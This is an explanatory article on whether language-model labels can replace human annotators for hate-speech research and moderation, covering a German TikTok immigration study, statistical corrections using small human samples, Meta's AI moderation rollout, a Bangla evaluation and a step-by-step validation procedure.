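Large models are expensive to run on millions of posts, so a researcher may use one to label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* tested whether this works as well as training on human labels. The researchers collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties and used a language model to pick out the 25,974 that concerned immigration. The task was to find hostility towards immigrants, not criticism of immigration policy.

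In an early trial, annotators answered a single question about this and hardly agreed (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). The researchers then split the judgement into two questions:

1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, through hostility, stereotypes, talk of deportation, or blame for social or economic problems?

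A comment counts as anti-immigrant only if it is judged both to concern immigration and to be hostile. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments this way. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 in a pilot and 0.43 in the main round. They agreed more about whether a comment concerned immigration (0.57 to 0.59) than about whether it was hostile (0.43 to 0.49).

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open model, answered the same two questions about the whole set. The researchers trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on about 1,020 comments with human majority labels. The table gives the classifiers' macro-F1 scores.

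| Training labels | German BERT | ModernGBERT | GBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| About 25,000 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| About 25,000 from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

For equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the crowdworkers' for three classifiers and more useful for ModernGBERT. About 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels were more useful than the human labels for every classifier except German BERT. They cost $28, plus $6 for filtering, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels. Qwen's labels were about as useful as the human ones.

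Only one crowdworker labelled each comment in the human training data. Majority votes would have been more reliable but would have cost at least three times as much. The result therefore shows that many model labels can train a better classifier than fewer single-person labels, but not that GPT-5.2 recognises hostility better than people do. Even the best classifier reached an F1 of only 0.66 for the anti-immigrant class.

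### Two questions instead of one

Asking two questions instead of one helped GPT-5.2 as well as the annotators. The model flagged 30.2% of the comments when asked a single question and 21.8% when asked both. On comments about welfare and economic competition, the share fell from 62% to 34%, almost exactly the human rate. With a single question, the model seems to have labeled some comments hostile because they mentioned immigration and had a negative tone. With separate questions, it had to assess whether the negative remarks were about immigrants.

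The researchers call the two-question format a prerequisite for their result, but their figures suggest it is less important. The format raised macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.050 when the classifiers had 3,800 labels, but with the full set the two formats' scores differed by at most 0.021.

GPT-5.2 probably flagged somewhat too many comments as anti-immigrant, even though its rate of 21.8% nearly equals the crowdworkers' 21.7% on the evaluation comments. The evaluation sample was deliberately weighted toward comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged with the single question (40% of the sample, compared with 30% of the whole set), and crowdworkers confirmed about half of those flags. Adjusted for this weighting, the crowdworkers' rate would probably be about 17% across the whole set. Qwen over-flagged more, at 30.6%, and this carried over to the classifiers trained on its labels. They made 3.2 false alarms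 for every comment they missed, compared with about 2.1 for classifiers trained on human or GPT-5.2 labels.

The test set still needed human labels, because with labels from GPT-5.2, classifiers would have scored higher for copying its mistakes, such as over-flagging comments about border control. An expert also relabeled 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88% of them.

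More labels, whether from humans or models, may not help with irony. One comment reads, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by *Leitkultur*, a German term for a dominant culture to which immigrants should adapt, and an emoji that suggests sarcasm. The writer could be mocking *Leitkultur* or mocking tolerance. Classifiers trained on human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen labels all contradicted the gold label with at least 88% confidence.

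### Drawing research conclusions

Researchers often label posts to compare groups, and even fairly accurate model labels can make these comparisons misleading. Suppose that 20% of posts are hateful in each of two online forums, A and B, and that a model catches 80% of the hateful posts in both. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in forum A but 15% in forum B, where people discuss more sensitive subjects. The model will then flag 20% of the posts in A and 28% of those in B. With 1,000 posts from each forum, this false difference would be highly statistically significant, and a larger sample would make it even more significant.

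*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often something like this happens. The researchers had 18 models label the texts for 37 tasks from earlier social science studies, producing 13 million labels. Three of the tasks used the hate speech data from *Latent Hatred*. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether texts containing a certain keyword belong to a class more often than other texts do. They ran each test with the human labels and with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels in whether a difference was significant or in its direction.

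The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. Random labels would have done so 53% of the time. The figure is an average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference and one for those where they did:

risk = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

For GPT-4o, the best of the 18, the three rates were 26%, 32% and 4%, which gives 31%. Even when its labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by 41% on average.

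These rates don't carry over directly to hate speech, since the risk varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some political tasks. The models tested are also well behind current ones. Many errors were on borderline hypotheses, where changing a few labels is enough to change whether a result is statistically significant. A new group of human annotators would probably change some of those conclusions too.

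The researchers found no significant correlation between this risk and agreement among human annotators, and they warn against automating a task just because humans agree on it. The warning is sensible, because a model can make systematic mistakes on posts that people find easy. But the finding doesn't show that human disagreement is harmless. Before the analysis, the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and they list agreement as perfect for most of the tasks where they could measure it, so there was little variation in agreement left to correlate with the risk.

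A researcher can also easily get a desired result on purpose by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68% of those with a real difference, some combination reversed it. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell whether the researcher tried many others first.

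### What 100 human labels can do

The same study found that using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false differences to around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when model labels were mixed with human ones but not corrected. This is partly because differences are rarely statistically significant in a sample of 100. Random labels produced even fewer false differences, about 8%, but missed 93% of the real ones. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model. Human labels had an advantage, though, because the researchers drew them from the same labels that defined the right answers.

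A researcher can also use a small human sample to correct the model's labels. To estimate the share of hateful posts, the simplest correction is:

corrected share = share the model flags in all posts + average of (human label − model label) in the human sample

Here a label is 1 for hateful and 0 for not hateful, and the posts that people label must be a random sample. In forum B, the model flags 28% of all posts as hateful. In the sample, it flags 8 percentage points more than people do, so the corrected share is 20%, subject to random error.

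That random error can be large. If forum B has many thousands of posts and people label 100 of them, the corrected share has a standard error of 3.9 points. Using only the 100 human labels would give 4.0 points, so the model adds almost nothing. The model helps more in forum A, where it produces fewer false alarms and the corrected share has a standard error of 2.8 points. A better method uses the human sample to estimate how much weight to give the model's labels, which would reduce the standard error in forum B to about 3.3 points.

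*Beyond Hard Labels*, from November 2026, compared these methods on 2,974 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The researchers estimated how the share of hate speech differs between Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, using human labels for 300 comments. They also tested whether using a model's probabilities (say, 70% "hate speech") instead of its single most likely label helps. The table gives the typical error of the estimates in percentage points.

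| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| Model labels, no correction | 4.86 | 5.51 | 3.26 |
| Simple correction, labels | 5.99 | 5.67 | 6.25 |
| Simple correction, probabilities | 5.78 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| Learned correction, labels | 4.86 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| Learned correction, probabilities | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.78 |

With single labels, the simple correction did worse than human labels alone, while the learned correction did 7% to 11% better for all three models. Using probabilities improved the learned correction further, but only slightly on this dataset. With 150 human-labelled comments, probabilities saved the equivalent of about 6% of the human labels for Claude and nothing for GPT-5.6 Luna. The savings were larger on the study's other two datasets, which covered opinion in news articles and types of protest. Researchers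 may as well keep the probabilities, since doing so costs nothing extra.

Qwen's uncorrected labels had the smallest error in the table, but a researcher would have needed human labels to know that. Uncorrected errors don't shrink as the number of posts grows, and they make confidence intervals misleading.

### Moderating posts

Meta has gone further than most companies in replacing human reviewers. It used language models for about half of its human moderation requests in 2025 and planned to raise this above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of a *Financial Times* report. Meta says its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more actual violations.

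Meta staff described the change differently to the *Guardian*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems often misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that break no rule. They also said that some teams have half the staff they once had, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta replied that people can appeal, but according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, appeals often go to more AI.

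Both accounts could be true, because overall accuracy can improve while accuracy on nuanced posts falls. Suppose reviewers wrongly judge 4% of easy posts and 20% of nuanced ones, and one post in 20 is nuanced. A system that misjudged 2.8% of the easy posts and 30% of the nuanced ones would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. But the employees' examples don't show how common such mistakes are, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs may notice failures more readily than successes.

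Meta's figures don't show whether model labels can replace human labels for hate speech, let alone implicit hate. They give a relative change without the number of mistakes people make, and they don't separate hate speech from fraud or nudity. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) has more detail, but its results are about scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation. Meta also claims there that the new systems understand regional code words and slang, but gives no measurement.

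Meta compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so "fewer mistakes than humans" means that the systems agree with these reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers do. This is a reasonable test of whether a system applies company policy, but it can't detect errors that the experienced reviewers also make. The Decoder adds that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions.

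Such a standard can also shift over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, and attributes it to changes in how the company trains reviewers and organises their work. Meta has since started using AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models both remove posts and estimate how much hate speech remains, the estimates will leave out any that all the models miss.

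If human reviewers checked only the posts that a model labels with low confidence, they would miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The TikTok classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. The share was 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen's.

### A test in Bangla

Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, but a system can cover a language without labelling it well. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. The models labelled each comment as "harassment", "offensive", "violence", "harmful", "propaganda" or "not hateful".

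The models did poorly, and larger ones were not reliably better. GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.42 when the prompt told it to answer as a politician, and Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the smaller models, scored about the same. Hasan and colleagues also changed the annotator's identity in the prompt, for example from male to female, and found that the labels often changed too. They treat any such change as bias. Researchers who want one consistent standard should therefore leave identities out of the prompt.

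The low scores don't clearly show that the models failed to recognise hate, because the labels overlap. One comment demands that somebody beat a cricket official with shoes and throw him out of the sport's national board. The gold label is "violence", so a model that answers "harassment" is marked wrong even though it detected the abuse. The comment also attacks an individual rather than a protected group. All 17 models are now old, and newer ones may do much better in Bangla, but a company that wants to moderate in Bangla would need to test this with Bangla speakers.

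### The cost to human moderators

Besides accuracy, one reason to use models is that people who read hateful and violent posts all day risk psychological harm. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* gives this as one of its motives for reducing human labelling. Its annotators knew what to expect and could stop at any time, but moderators don't always have that choice. New America's *Meta's Missteps* describes a 2022 lawsuit in which a Kenyan moderator claimed that a subcontractor had advertised the job without mentioning moderation or graphic material.

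This is a strong argument for automating the most repetitive and graphic work, even where a model is only about as accurate as a person. The argument is weaker where the model is clearly worse, because the harm then moves from moderators to the people targeted by hate speech. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* acknowledges that moderation has long relied on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma", but warns that cuts to Meta's safety teams endanger users in countries where online abuse has turned into offline persecution.

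### How to validate a model on a new dataset

Validation needs people to read hundreds or a few thousand posts, which is far fewer than full human labelling would take. A researcher with 10,000 unlabelled posts could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the definition of hate speech, the protected groups and whose judgement counts. Give annotators and models the same instructions and the same material, including images or earlier replies if the task depends on them.
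2. List the models and task designs to test before seeing any results, and report all of them afterwards. Include at least two designs, since a model's labels can change with the way the task is set up.
3. Run a first model on all the posts and sort them into three groups: posts with a slur, posts without a slur that the model flags, and posts without a slur that it doesn't flag. Draw a random sample from each group and record what fraction it is.
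4. Have at least three people label every sampled post without seeing the model's answer or explanation, and keep each person's vote. Ask other annotators whether each post expresses its meaning openly or indirectly.
5. Use half of the sample to choose a model and prompt, and keep the other half for the final test.
6. Calculate recall for explicit hate, recall for implicit hate and the share of harmless posts flagged, each with a margin of error. Count each sampled post as many times as the number of posts it represents.
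7. Compare the model with individual annotators on the same posts, for example with the alternative annotator test, weighted so that rare hateful posts count.

Posts that the model doesn't flag are tedious to label, because nearly all of them are harmless, but they are the only place to find the implicit hate that it misses. The TikTok researchers used GPT-5.2 to check 500 comments that their filter had discarded, but this check can't reveal hate that GPT-5.2 also misses.

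Suppose that the model flags 1,500 of the posts without slurs and leaves 8,000 unflagged, and that people label 300 from each group. They find 120 cases of implicit hate among the flagged posts and three among the others. Each flagged post in the sample represents five posts, and each unflagged one represents about 27, so the model caught an estimated 600 cases and missed 80, a recall of 88%. Using the unweighted counts, 120 of 123, would overstate recall at 98%.

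Three missed posts are also too few to estimate recall precisely, and the true value could be from about 72% to 97%. If people labelled 1,500 unflagged posts and found 15 cases, the range would narrow to about 82% to 93%. At the TikTok study's rate of about eight cents a label, collecting three labels for each of those posts would cost roughly $370.

The last check depends on the purpose. If the labels will train a small classifier, the researcher should train it and test it on the human labels. For a statistical comparison, the human sample should cover every group being compared, so that the researcher can correct errors that differ between groups. A moderation system needs separate results for each language and target group, and a fresh human sample every few months, because users invent new coded terms. If a model does well on explicit hate but clearly worse than the annotators on implicit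 hate, it can still label the posts with slurs while people read a larger share of the rest.
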